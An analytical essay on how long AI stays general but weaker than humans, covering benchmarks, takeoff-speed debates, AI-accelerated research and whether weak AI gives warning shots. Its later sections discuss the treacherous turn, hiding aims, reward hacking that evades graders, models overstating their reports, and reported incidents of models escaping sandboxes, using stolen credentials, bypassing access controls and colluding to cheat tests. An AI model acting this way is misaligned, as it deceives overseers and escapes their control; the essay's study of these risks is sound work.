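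The results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people, working without calculators or the internet, answered the first question in each group and got 90.8 per cent right. The best models scored higher on a single try. The human score had also risen from 80.3 per cent after the researchers removed every question that fewer than three of the four people could answer.

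Nobody asked the same person to answer all four versions, let alone four times each. If a person's mistakes were random, someone with an accuracy of 90.8 per cent would get four questions in a row right about 68 per cent of the time. A careful person with something at stake would probably do better. Still, this test has no human score for consistency, so it can't support the often-repeated contrast between brilliant, unreliable machines and dependable humans.

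But the models make different mistakes from humans, as the idea of strange intelligence would suggest. Questions that all four people answered correctly were no easier for the models than questions that one person got wrong. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, though the researchers had checked that it was clear and needed the same reasoning as the other three.

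Vision is the clearest weakness. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More time to think helped little with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason before answering, its consistency fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones. The model seems to have trouble taking in the picture, and more reasoning can't supply what it missed.

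The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which may explain why they found this weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that researchers should instead establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. Models also had consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, which cover seven kinds of perception, from reading text to tracking objects.

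### Does "weaker than human" still fit?

GPT-3 could fairly be described as general but weaker than humans. Outside conversation and general knowledge, it did worse than an ordinary adult at most things an adult can do, so almost any weighting of its abilities would have ranked it lower. GPT-5 was harder to place because it got full marks in mathematics and reading but none for forming memories.

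"Weaker than humans" is no longer a good overall description of the leading models of December 2026. They can answer short written questions better than most people, including questions that researchers chose because earlier models got them wrong. They have solved mathematical problems that no person could. Someone who calls them weaker than humans overall has to give a great deal of weight to a few abilities.

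There is a case for using stricter averages. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent on their scale and still have a kind of amnesia. Fourati's stricter averages include the geometric mean, which would give a system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth only about 25 per cent. The more sensible figure depends on the job. Amnesia hardly matters for a system that proves one theorem at a time, but it would disable one that has to run a school.

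The missing ability also matters because, if general intelligence is the capacity to learn, a test of short, separate questions leaves out most of it, however many the models get right. The low scores for memory and adaptation date from 2025, and Kelly and colleagues tested neither ability. "Weaker than human" is now best used only for particular abilities. It clearly fits some kinds of visual perception and probably still fits learning from a small amount of experience and remembering the result.

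## How long does AI stay weak once it is general?

GPT-3 was general but weak in 2020, and by late 2026 the leading models were no longer weaker than people overall. Language models were therefore weak general intelligences for roughly five years, give or take a year or so depending on where one draws the line. Many of Yudkowsky's readers had expected this stage to be much shorter, largely because of a chart he published in 2008.

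### Einstein and the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line in two ways. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the minds people have to deal with. In his own version, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot are almost at the same point because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them. The chimpanzee is much further from both of them than they are from each other.

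The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this chart in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky thought this badly underrated what was possible. Human brains, including Einstein's, evolved for hunting and arguing with other people, and multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. A mind designed for physics might do far better at it than Einstein did.

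So the chart's main point was that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. The chart has no time axis, so it doesn't support the forecast many people took from it, that AI would cross the human range almost at once. A small change in a design can take years to discover, as Grace's rocket cars illustrate. But Yudkowsky did expect AI to improve very quickly. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that an AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and he ruled out years or decades.

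### How long did chess and Go take?

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, at first found the second reading convincing. On that view, AI might match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He used Go as evidence. In 1997, the best Go program beat an 11-year-old, but only with a large handicap in its favour. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

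Go can support either a long or a short period of weakness, depending on where one starts counting. Programs took about twenty years to improve from a child's level to a champion's, but only six months to get from beating their first professional to beating a champion. Chess more clearly supports a long period, since programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, according to data Grace collected.

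By 2017, Alexander was looking for an explanation of such slow crossings. Besides harmful mutations, he considered three possibilities.

His first alternative was that people use very little of their brains for chess. He imagined a child whose expensive computer is locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it is extremely slow however fast the computer is. A poor chess player may likewise have a superb brain that evolved for other things. The worst human play would then be close to the worst possible play, and almost all progress in chess would fall inside the human range. Alexander objected that driverless cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, even though people drive with abilities they did evolve, such as eyesight and coordination.

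Alexander next suggested that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A driverless car reacts instantly and never gets lost, but it may fail on an icy road. Such a machine's average performance could stay within the human range for years. Still, Alexander found it suspicious that these averages landed there so often. A reader made the good point that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, so nobody races a computer at filling in a spreadsheet.

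His last suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that starts at zero and gains four points a year reaches the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after fifty, so most of its development takes place within the human range. If its score instead doubles every five years, it goes from the village idiot to Einstein in ten years. The time an AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on how its score grows as well as on how wide the range is.

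Alexander's evidence for such a wide range was thin. He noted that brain volume in one sample of 46 men ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and said this spread was about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. By his own figures, that gap is 550 cubic centimetres or more, somewhat larger than the spread of 450, and volume is a poor guide to intelligence. He also saw that AI might need a long time to cross a wide range, but that evolution crossed it quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

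One of his readers had a simpler explanation for the slow progress in chess. The old programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 30 times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, they need nearly ten years to gain that one move. Programmers found ways to skip many hopeless lines, which helped a great deal, but the basic problem remained. AlphaGo improved much faster because it had learned which moves were worth considering. On this account, chess took fifty years because of the method the programs used, and a general AI with a better method might need much less time.

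### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", and blamed this partly on youthful idealism. But he argued that the crossing had taken less than 7 per cent (about five years) of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released by OpenAI in 2024. He added that he had won a clear bet with his peers on the subject, apparently about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

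In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that the chart was about how much room there is above Einstein, which language models had done nothing to disprove. Yudkowsky answered that he had conceded only that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

Measuring the crossing as a share of AI's history makes it look shorter than it was in practice. Five years is much longer than the weeks or hours he had once spoken of. In five years, companies can release several generations of a product, and governments can pass laws. The share also looks small because the 75 years include long periods when few people worked on AI and computers were feeble.

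His later starting date supports his claim better. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If GPT-4o really was at the village idiot's level, AI went from there to beyond the best human mathematicians in two and a half years. But models haven't finished crossing that range in vision or, probably, in learning from a little experience. The chart places each mind at a single point, so it can't represent a system with such uneven abilities.

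The chart was partly right about how models differ. A participant in the 2025 discussion noted that the best models and the merely good ones have similar designs and training, with various improvements in the details. Yudkowsky described Einstein and the village idiot in much the same way.

### Why wasn't the crossing faster?

Some participants concluded that human ability simply varies more than the similarity of human brains suggests. Christiano had once used running to estimate how much it varies. Half-marathon times in one race had a standard deviation of more than 10 per cent. If the mathematician John von Neumann was four standard deviations above average, then going from an ordinary person to von Neumann is like making a car go about 50 per cent faster. Christiano found that each improvement of that size in the land speed record had taken around eight years. If computing improves ten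 times as fast as cars did, the same step would take less than a year. He admitted that this seemed to undermine his own case for slow progress, and wasn't sure what to make of the comparison. It is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether a standard deviation in thinking resembles one in running.

Ruthenis explained AI's slow crossing of the human range by how language models learn. A new model goes from knowing nothing to being roughly human-like within months because it imitates vast amounts of human writing. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people but much less that would teach a model to think like a genius, so progress beyond that point depends on people inventing new methods. On this view, the gap between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one may still be small, and an AI that didn't learn by imitation might cross it quickly. Similarly, a model that makes up for poor learning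 with vast knowledge may move through the human range more slowly than one that learns well.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that measured progress had not slowed. One common measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a person would need for the hardest software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Between 2019 and 2024, that estimate doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt said the trend had continued after GPT-4 at the same rate or slightly faster.

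At that rate, going from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take an eight-hour day requires almost nine doublings, or a little over five years. So steady progress, with no pause or jump, can produce a weak stage about as long as the one people saw.

Ruthenis replied that Greenblatt was measuring the wrong thing, because the rapid climb happens inside a single training run and Greenblatt's trend compares finished models. Another participant thought they might agree about the facts but be judging suddenness over different periods. That seems right, but they still disagree about the future. If Greenblatt's trend is the better guide, the last few years show roughly how fast AI will keep improving, but if Ruthenis is right, they show only how fast it can improve through imitation followed by human tinkering.

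### Would slightly worse AI change the world first?

The most often cited argument for gradual progress comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He argued that the slightly worse AI will already transform the world.

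Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At present it takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one means 100 per cent. Christiano's takeoff is "slow" in the sense that people would see extraordinary changes for some years before the most powerful systems arrived, but it would still be faster than anything in economic history.

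Investors also have a strong reason to fund weaker AI first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, another company could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that only transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano wasn't certain of any of this, and Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

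In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse version would exist but denied that it had to matter, because a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and still have almost none of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost did, and it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. No cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions the year before Bitcoin.

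He also doubted that better AI would quickly show up in economic statistics, because laws and bureaucracies limit how fast anyone can use it. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour saves little time if design already takes only a day and approval takes months. So he expected world output to stay on its usual path until an AI became powerful enough to ignore those limits. He agreed that AIs unlike humans might come first, and wrote that if GPT-3 was one of them, the clock had already started, "for all the good it does".

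These examples show that Christiano's conclusion isn't guaranteed, but they are a biased selection. Each is an invention with a sharp threshold, such as flying or not flying. Cars, ships and computers were useful while they were still bad, and people improved them for decades. By December 2026, language models clearly resembled this second group more. People paid for weak models, and the money helped to build stronger ones. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

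Christiano's prediction about world output remains untested. Output has not come close to doubling in four years. One participant in the 2025 discussion concluded that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't begun, so nobody could yet say whether it was slow. Another reviewed the 2021 debate and judged that Christiano had done slightly better overall, because he had expected more investment and revenue before the most powerful systems and a smoother rise in programming ability. Yudkowsky had made the better forecast about the mathematics olympiad.

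Alexander once illustrated a sudden takeoff with a hypothetical AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, after years of visible progress, but it has not started building a ring. Great intellectual ability in one subject arrived well before control over the physical world, and neither side's simple curves included that kind of gap.

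### Gradual progress can still be quick

Even if Christiano is right that there will be no sudden jump, the weak stage could be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises only slightly from one millimetre to the next but is still very steep.

The researcher Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. He divided the size of that gap by the speed of progress, measuring both in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

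| Davidson's assumptions | Extra effective computing needed | Growth per year | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | about 3-fold | 16 years |

The longest of these cases lasts 32 times as long as the shortest, though none contains a jump. Davidson's estimates are now several years old, and his starting point of 20 per cent doesn't match the start of weak general intelligence, which could do very little paid work at first. The calculation is still useful because it separates the width of the gap from the speed of progress. People often confuse the two, but a wide gap can close quickly if progress is fast enough.

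### A sudden jump from a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the history of language models reveals little about the most dangerous systems. He argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that language models will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a still undiscovered learning method that is closer to the human brain's.

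His evidence that such a method exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it have to fit into the human genome, so he thinks the basic method must be fairly simple. People have learned farming, science and computer programming without any change to this design.

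Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI would have an unusually short weak stage because it would not learn by imitating text. Imitation makes a language model useful early, but he thinks it also limits the model to roughly what people already know. The new kind would be more like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would have to learn from scratch, and for most of that time it would be worse than a language model at anything people wanted, so few outsiders would pay attention. But whatever let it reach human understanding would also take it beyond that level, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play.

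He guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years. It might even happen within a single training run. He thinks one gaming graphics processor might be enough to train and run a human-level system. By comparison, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, assumes millions of person-years of research for the same step.

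Byrnes anticipated Christiano's reply that speed, size and the ability to copy a program could all be used early to make up for some other weakness. He answered that slow progress needs a bottleneck, and each of these easy advantages would remove one. He couldn't think of a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but still keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

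That is a reasonable challenge, but failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, because engineers regularly meet obstacles they didn't foresee. Byrnes's readers suggested some possible obstacles. The brain may rely on many details that don't follow from one simple principle, and researchers would have to find them one at a time. Several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind current language models, perform about as well but not much better, which may mean that all learning methods face the same limits and that most gains come from size. Another reader replied that those alternatives might share a limit only because they all take the same general approach.

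Computing power is less likely to be the obstacle. In 2025, one reader estimated that a human brain's lifetime of computation cost about $200,000, and would cost perhaps $30,000 by 2030. Many small groups can afford experiments on that scale. The same reader thought this alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough within ten years above about 25 per cent.

Later events have cast doubt on part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, and he used the unsolved Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he stood by his general view but regretted using the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better and still aren't going to take over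 the world. Language models might likewise improve forever at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. This version is easier to defend but harder to test unless he names the abilities in advance. His 2025 essay did name one, the ability to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help.

Language models might also find the new method themselves. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* considers what happens if their ability to do original mathematics keeps growing without limit. Their ability to do every other kind of original work might grow too, including research on AI that isn't based on today's neural networks. A language model with poor general judgement could then invent an AI that has good judgement.

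### When might a new method arrive?

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that powerful AI need not be far away even if language models fall short. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is another nine years. More generally, if the current method has led for T years, the chance that it leads for at least t more is T/(T + t). For T = 9, the chance of a replacement within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 per cent. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25 per cent chance within about five years.

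Alexander expects a new method to mature quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building bigger systems, and today's companies already have the computers for that. He thinks progress would probably resume from wherever language models had stopped.

Lindy's law is a crude way to predict discoveries, because it uses only the age of the current method and leaves out what people know about the alternatives. Still, it is a fair reason to doubt that needing a new method means having decades. It also shows how a weak stage could seem to be stretching out and then end with little warning.

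### When AI speeds up AI research

AI can do AI research, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. Byrnes cites a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Byrnes expects a sudden rise because he thinks the difficulty will be low once someone finds the right method. Most people who expect language models to take off quickly think the difficulty is high and rising, but they expect AI to increase the effort even faster.

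Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year. Each doubling speeds up research by some factor, but the next one takes more work because the easy discoveries run out.

| Doubling | Research becomes 2 times as fast, work grows 1.5-fold | Both grow equally | Research becomes 1.5 times as fast, work grows 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
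| Third | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 12 months | 38 months |

In the first case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and even an endless series would be over within four years. The limits of computers, factories and physics would stop the doublings long before that, but ability could rise enormously first. In the last case, progress slows down even though AI helps with research the whole time.

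Christiano accepts that AI will improve AI, but expects systems that are mediocre at it before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between the two might be a month. He compared AI improving AI to a nuclear pile, where raising the number of new neutrons per neutron from 0.999 to 1.001 crosses the same kind of threshold as in the chain of ideas described earlier. He is right about chain reactions, but research depends on several things at once. If AI instantly did half of all research work and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work.

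In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules compulsory.

The effect is hard to measure. Anthropic surveyed people who used its models and cited the results in its February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) found the survey poor evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in AI research.

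METR later gained access to internal data, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. If that pace held, a weakness that would have taken another three years to fix at the old pace would take 18 months. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

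*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports on research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of these tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over and presumably kept many that they expected the agents to fail, so the 46 per cent does not measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does.

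Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem, even though they already knew about the human method.

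These results are compatible. AI can speed up research by running experiments and writing code while people still supply most of the important ideas. An original idea in mathematics is also easier to check than a new training method, which needs expensive experiments to test it. The feedback has therefore started, but it isn't clear which column of the table it fits. Progress that has doubled in speed once could keep accelerating, or it could settle at the new speed after AI has taken over all the routine work.

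### Forecasts from the same evidence

Two sets of forecasts from November 2026 showed how much informed people disagreed about this evidence. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the person who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

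Seventeen days later, the AI researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

The two forecasts describe slightly different events. Beating experts is easier than automating everything, since automation also requires companies to buy the machines and reorganise their work. But the disagreement is real, because Erdil gave a lower probability even with an extra year.

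The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The estimate is relevant, but it covers a short period and well-specified tasks, and the forecast requires AI to also speed up choosing research problems and having good ideas. Epoch AI's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will. The experiment is weaker evidence for a delay until 2040, because it tested only a few models on one problem, and models have often gone from failing a test to passing it within a year or two.

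Both sides can accept that weak general AI came first. Its remaining weaknesses, such as poor learning from experience, could disappear by the end of 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right, or some could last well into the 2030s on a forecast like Erdil's. Knowing that there is a weak stage doesn't help us choose between these forecasts, because its length depends on how hard the systems are to improve and how much effort people, and eventually AIs, put into improving them.

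## Would weak general AI give warning of what stronger AI will do?

A weak general AI with harmful aims might act on them too soon and fail, giving people a chance to fix the problem before anyone built a stronger one. AI researchers call a visible, survivable failure of this kind a warning shot. Language models were general but weak for about five years, which was long enough for some warnings. But learning from weak systems also requires three things, any of which can happen without the others: the systems have to fail where people can see them, people have to understand what went wrong, and what they learn has to hold for stronger systems.

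### Why harmful aims might show early

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, whom Goertzel quotes in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, argues that a machine that ignores what it knows about the meaning of one instruction should do the same with others. He applies this to a scenario that people who worry about AI sometimes imagine, in which a machine told to make humans happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, although it knows that nobody meant this. Such a machine would have looked defective long before, and nobody would have put it in charge of anything. Asked to put a red block on a green one, for example, it might have written a sonnet and explained that its planner had rated the sonnet as the best way to comply.

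This is a good argument about a machine that can't connect its plans with its knowledge, but it doesn't cover one that understands instructions and follows them only because doing so currently suits its aims.

Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis, the subject of his 2016 article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, is about a system whose intelligence grows from below the human level up to it. He thinks such a system will very probably come to hold human values if its teachers train it thoroughly in them through real interactions, and if it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as they ask. He argues that for a system with limited resources, adopting the values is "much easier than learning to fake them". Keeping up lies soon gets complicated, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting its ways sincerely.

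According to the Alignment Forum page *Treacherous Turn*, people sometimes call Goertzel's scenario a "sordid stumble". In this scenario, an AI that had failed to acquire human values would reveal this while it was still bad at lying and too weak to resist correction.

The condition about computing power is a serious limitation, because developers give today's models far more than the minimum. Goertzel also compares only two possibilities, real values and faked ones. A system might instead learn a rough version of human values that matches the real ones in every situation its teachers tried. It would not be lying, and nobody would notice the error until the system met a situation where the two versions differed. Human values are complicated, which makes them hard to fake, as Goertzel says, but also hard to learn exactly. As *Treacherous Turn* notes, many tasks reward an AI for becoming more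 capable, while few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human.

### The Leeroy Jenkins principle

Even if most AIs could hide harmful aims, a single foolish one might expose the danger. The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this idea after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets them all killed.

To show that an AI can be general and still foolish, titotal imagines uploading the mind of a bricklayer who drinks, gambles and believes the Earth is flat. The upload could attempt any task a person can, and thousands of copies might transform the economy, but a copy that tried to take over the world would probably fail early.

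titotal then built some simple models, with a warning not to take the numbers seriously. In the first, 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over. Each needs ten years to reach its target, say an 80 per cent chance of winning, but has to guess how long this will take. The guesses follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two. Each AI attacks when its guessed time is up, so the date of the first attack depends only on the most overconfident AI.

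The lowest of 1,000 such guesses is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the middle. With a middle of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, that is about 3.5 years. With fewer AIs, the lowest guess is less extreme.

| Number of AIs | Average time of first attack | Chance that no AI attacks early | Chance that the first attack is at least four years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | almost zero | almost certain |
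| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 21% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 7% |

titotal thought that with three AIs, an attack four or more years early was about as likely as one on time. By this calculation it is only about half as likely, so a world with few plotting AIs would give weaker warnings than titotal suggests.

The model also assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistake, and so might different AIs with similar training. If the AIs shared nine-tenths of the variance in their guesses, the first of 1,000 attacks would come after about eight years on average instead of 3.5. If they shared all of it, they would attack together, with an even chance of being ready. Early warning therefore depends on the number of different kinds of AI, which is far smaller than the number of copies running.

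In a second model, developers release the AIs over five years. The time an AI needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one for the latest, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker attacked 7.6 years too early. The weaker AIs are released first and guess least accurately, so they usually attack before the best ones exist.

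titotal also found a version in which the AIs win. Developers release them over 50 years, the time needed falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. An AI from the first year that is too optimistic by three standard deviations still waits 70 years. The last AI needs only one year and judges it accurately, so it attacks in about year 51, before any of the early ones. If the time needed starts at 70 years instead of 100, the overoptimistic early AI attacks in year 40 and people get their warning. Early failures are therefore less likely if AI improves quickly compared with how badly the first systems misjudge their chances, which is one reason the length of the weak stage matters.

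All these models predict when an AI would attack, but not whether it would win. An AI that attacks a year early may still have a good chance of winning. An AI that knew its guesses were unreliable might also wait several extra years to be safe. titotal replies that waiting is also risky because people may discover the plan or a newer AI with different aims may arrive first. An AI that valued victory highly enough might even accept a one-in-a-million chance. It is therefore plausible that some AI wouldn't wait, but only if there are plenty of AIs with harmful aims.

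If there are no such warnings, titotal expects warnings from other sources. People who misuse AI will probably try to rob a bank or take over a company before anyone tries to take over the world, because these crimes are easier and more people want to commit them. A well-meaning AI could also cause a disaster through a bad enough mistake, and the public might not care that the harm was accidental.

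### The treacherous turn

The main reason not to count on warnings from weak general AI is the treacherous turn, which Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Its aims need not change. At first, it gets more by trading and cooperating than by force, and appearing friendly gives its developers less reason to shut it down or alter its goals. Once it can take what it wants and resist correction, it no longer has these reasons to cooperate.

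If Bostrom is right, the good behaviour of a weak AI is poor evidence about a strong one. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is only pretending to be safe. A perfect pretender passes every test, so a clean record leaves the chance at 20 per cent. If you knew that any pretender would slip up once in every 100 tests, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of passing 200 in a row, and 200 passes would lower the 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. If a pretender would slip up only once in 10,000 tests, the same record would lower it only to 19.7 per cent. Tests of behaviour are therefore less informative about strong systems, where a mistake would matter most, than about weak ones.

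An AI could turn against people without ever having pretended to be helpful. For example, an AI might want people to smile. While its abilities are roughly human, the best way to get smiles is to be helpful, and it may never consider anything else. Much later, it might become capable enough to see that it could replace people with something that smiles all the time. Its makers would have had no warning, because its years of help had been sincere.

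### How much ability does it take to hide an aim?

Hiding an aim can take very little ability. A person who despises their employer can hide it for years by doing the job well, without inventing elaborate lies. Goertzel's web of lies is a problem mainly for an AI that has already broken the rules and has to cover it up.

Waiting for the right moment to carry out a harmful plan is much harder than forming one. The AI has to realise that people would object to its aims, pass up tempting chances to act on them, behave consistently across many conversations and judge when it is strong enough to win. A system might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at guessing whether anyone will notice. Warnings are most likely if AI can form harmful plans well before it can judge when to wait, and the uneven abilities of current systems make such a gap possible. But an uneven system could also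 have good social judgement and little ability to do damage, in which case it would have learned to wait before it became dangerous.

The gap may depend on how the AI learns. A language model has learned from many stories about spies and patient traitors, and from discussions of the treacherous turn, so it could pick up the idea of waiting very early. The kind of AI that Byrnes expects would learn largely from scratch, so it might have to be caught misbehaving before it learned that people correct the misbehavior they notice.

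Training could also close the gap by accident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explaining that when an automated grader fails to detect a model's cheating, the model still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat the same way again. If the grader catches only clumsy cheating, training will favour cheating that is hard to catch, even if nobody has taught the model to deceive and it has no long-term plan.

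Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers one advantage over people who deal with human liars. But this advantage may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI tested its model Astra and found a substantial decline in how much this written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, report that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and that the models apparently chose this target themselves to get information they needed for the test.

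By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In each case, a model ignored instructions or did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. For example, some models got around access controls or used resources nobody had given them.

Failures do occur, and in one respect these resemble the stumble Goertzel describes. In two of the cases Forlini describes, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model then took the action, leaving a record that a careful schemer would avoid.

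But the failures were much less visible than the stumble scenario suggests. Three of the four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but the company didn't learn of them until August or September. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its staff also took weeks to notice that a group of models was exchanging notes on how to cheat in tests. The staff cleaned up the system after discovering that these models had reached the internet, but the models got out again two days later without anyone noticing. The models left evidence, but nobody examined it in time. A stronger AI might do irreversible damage in much less time than OpenAI took to find some of these cases.

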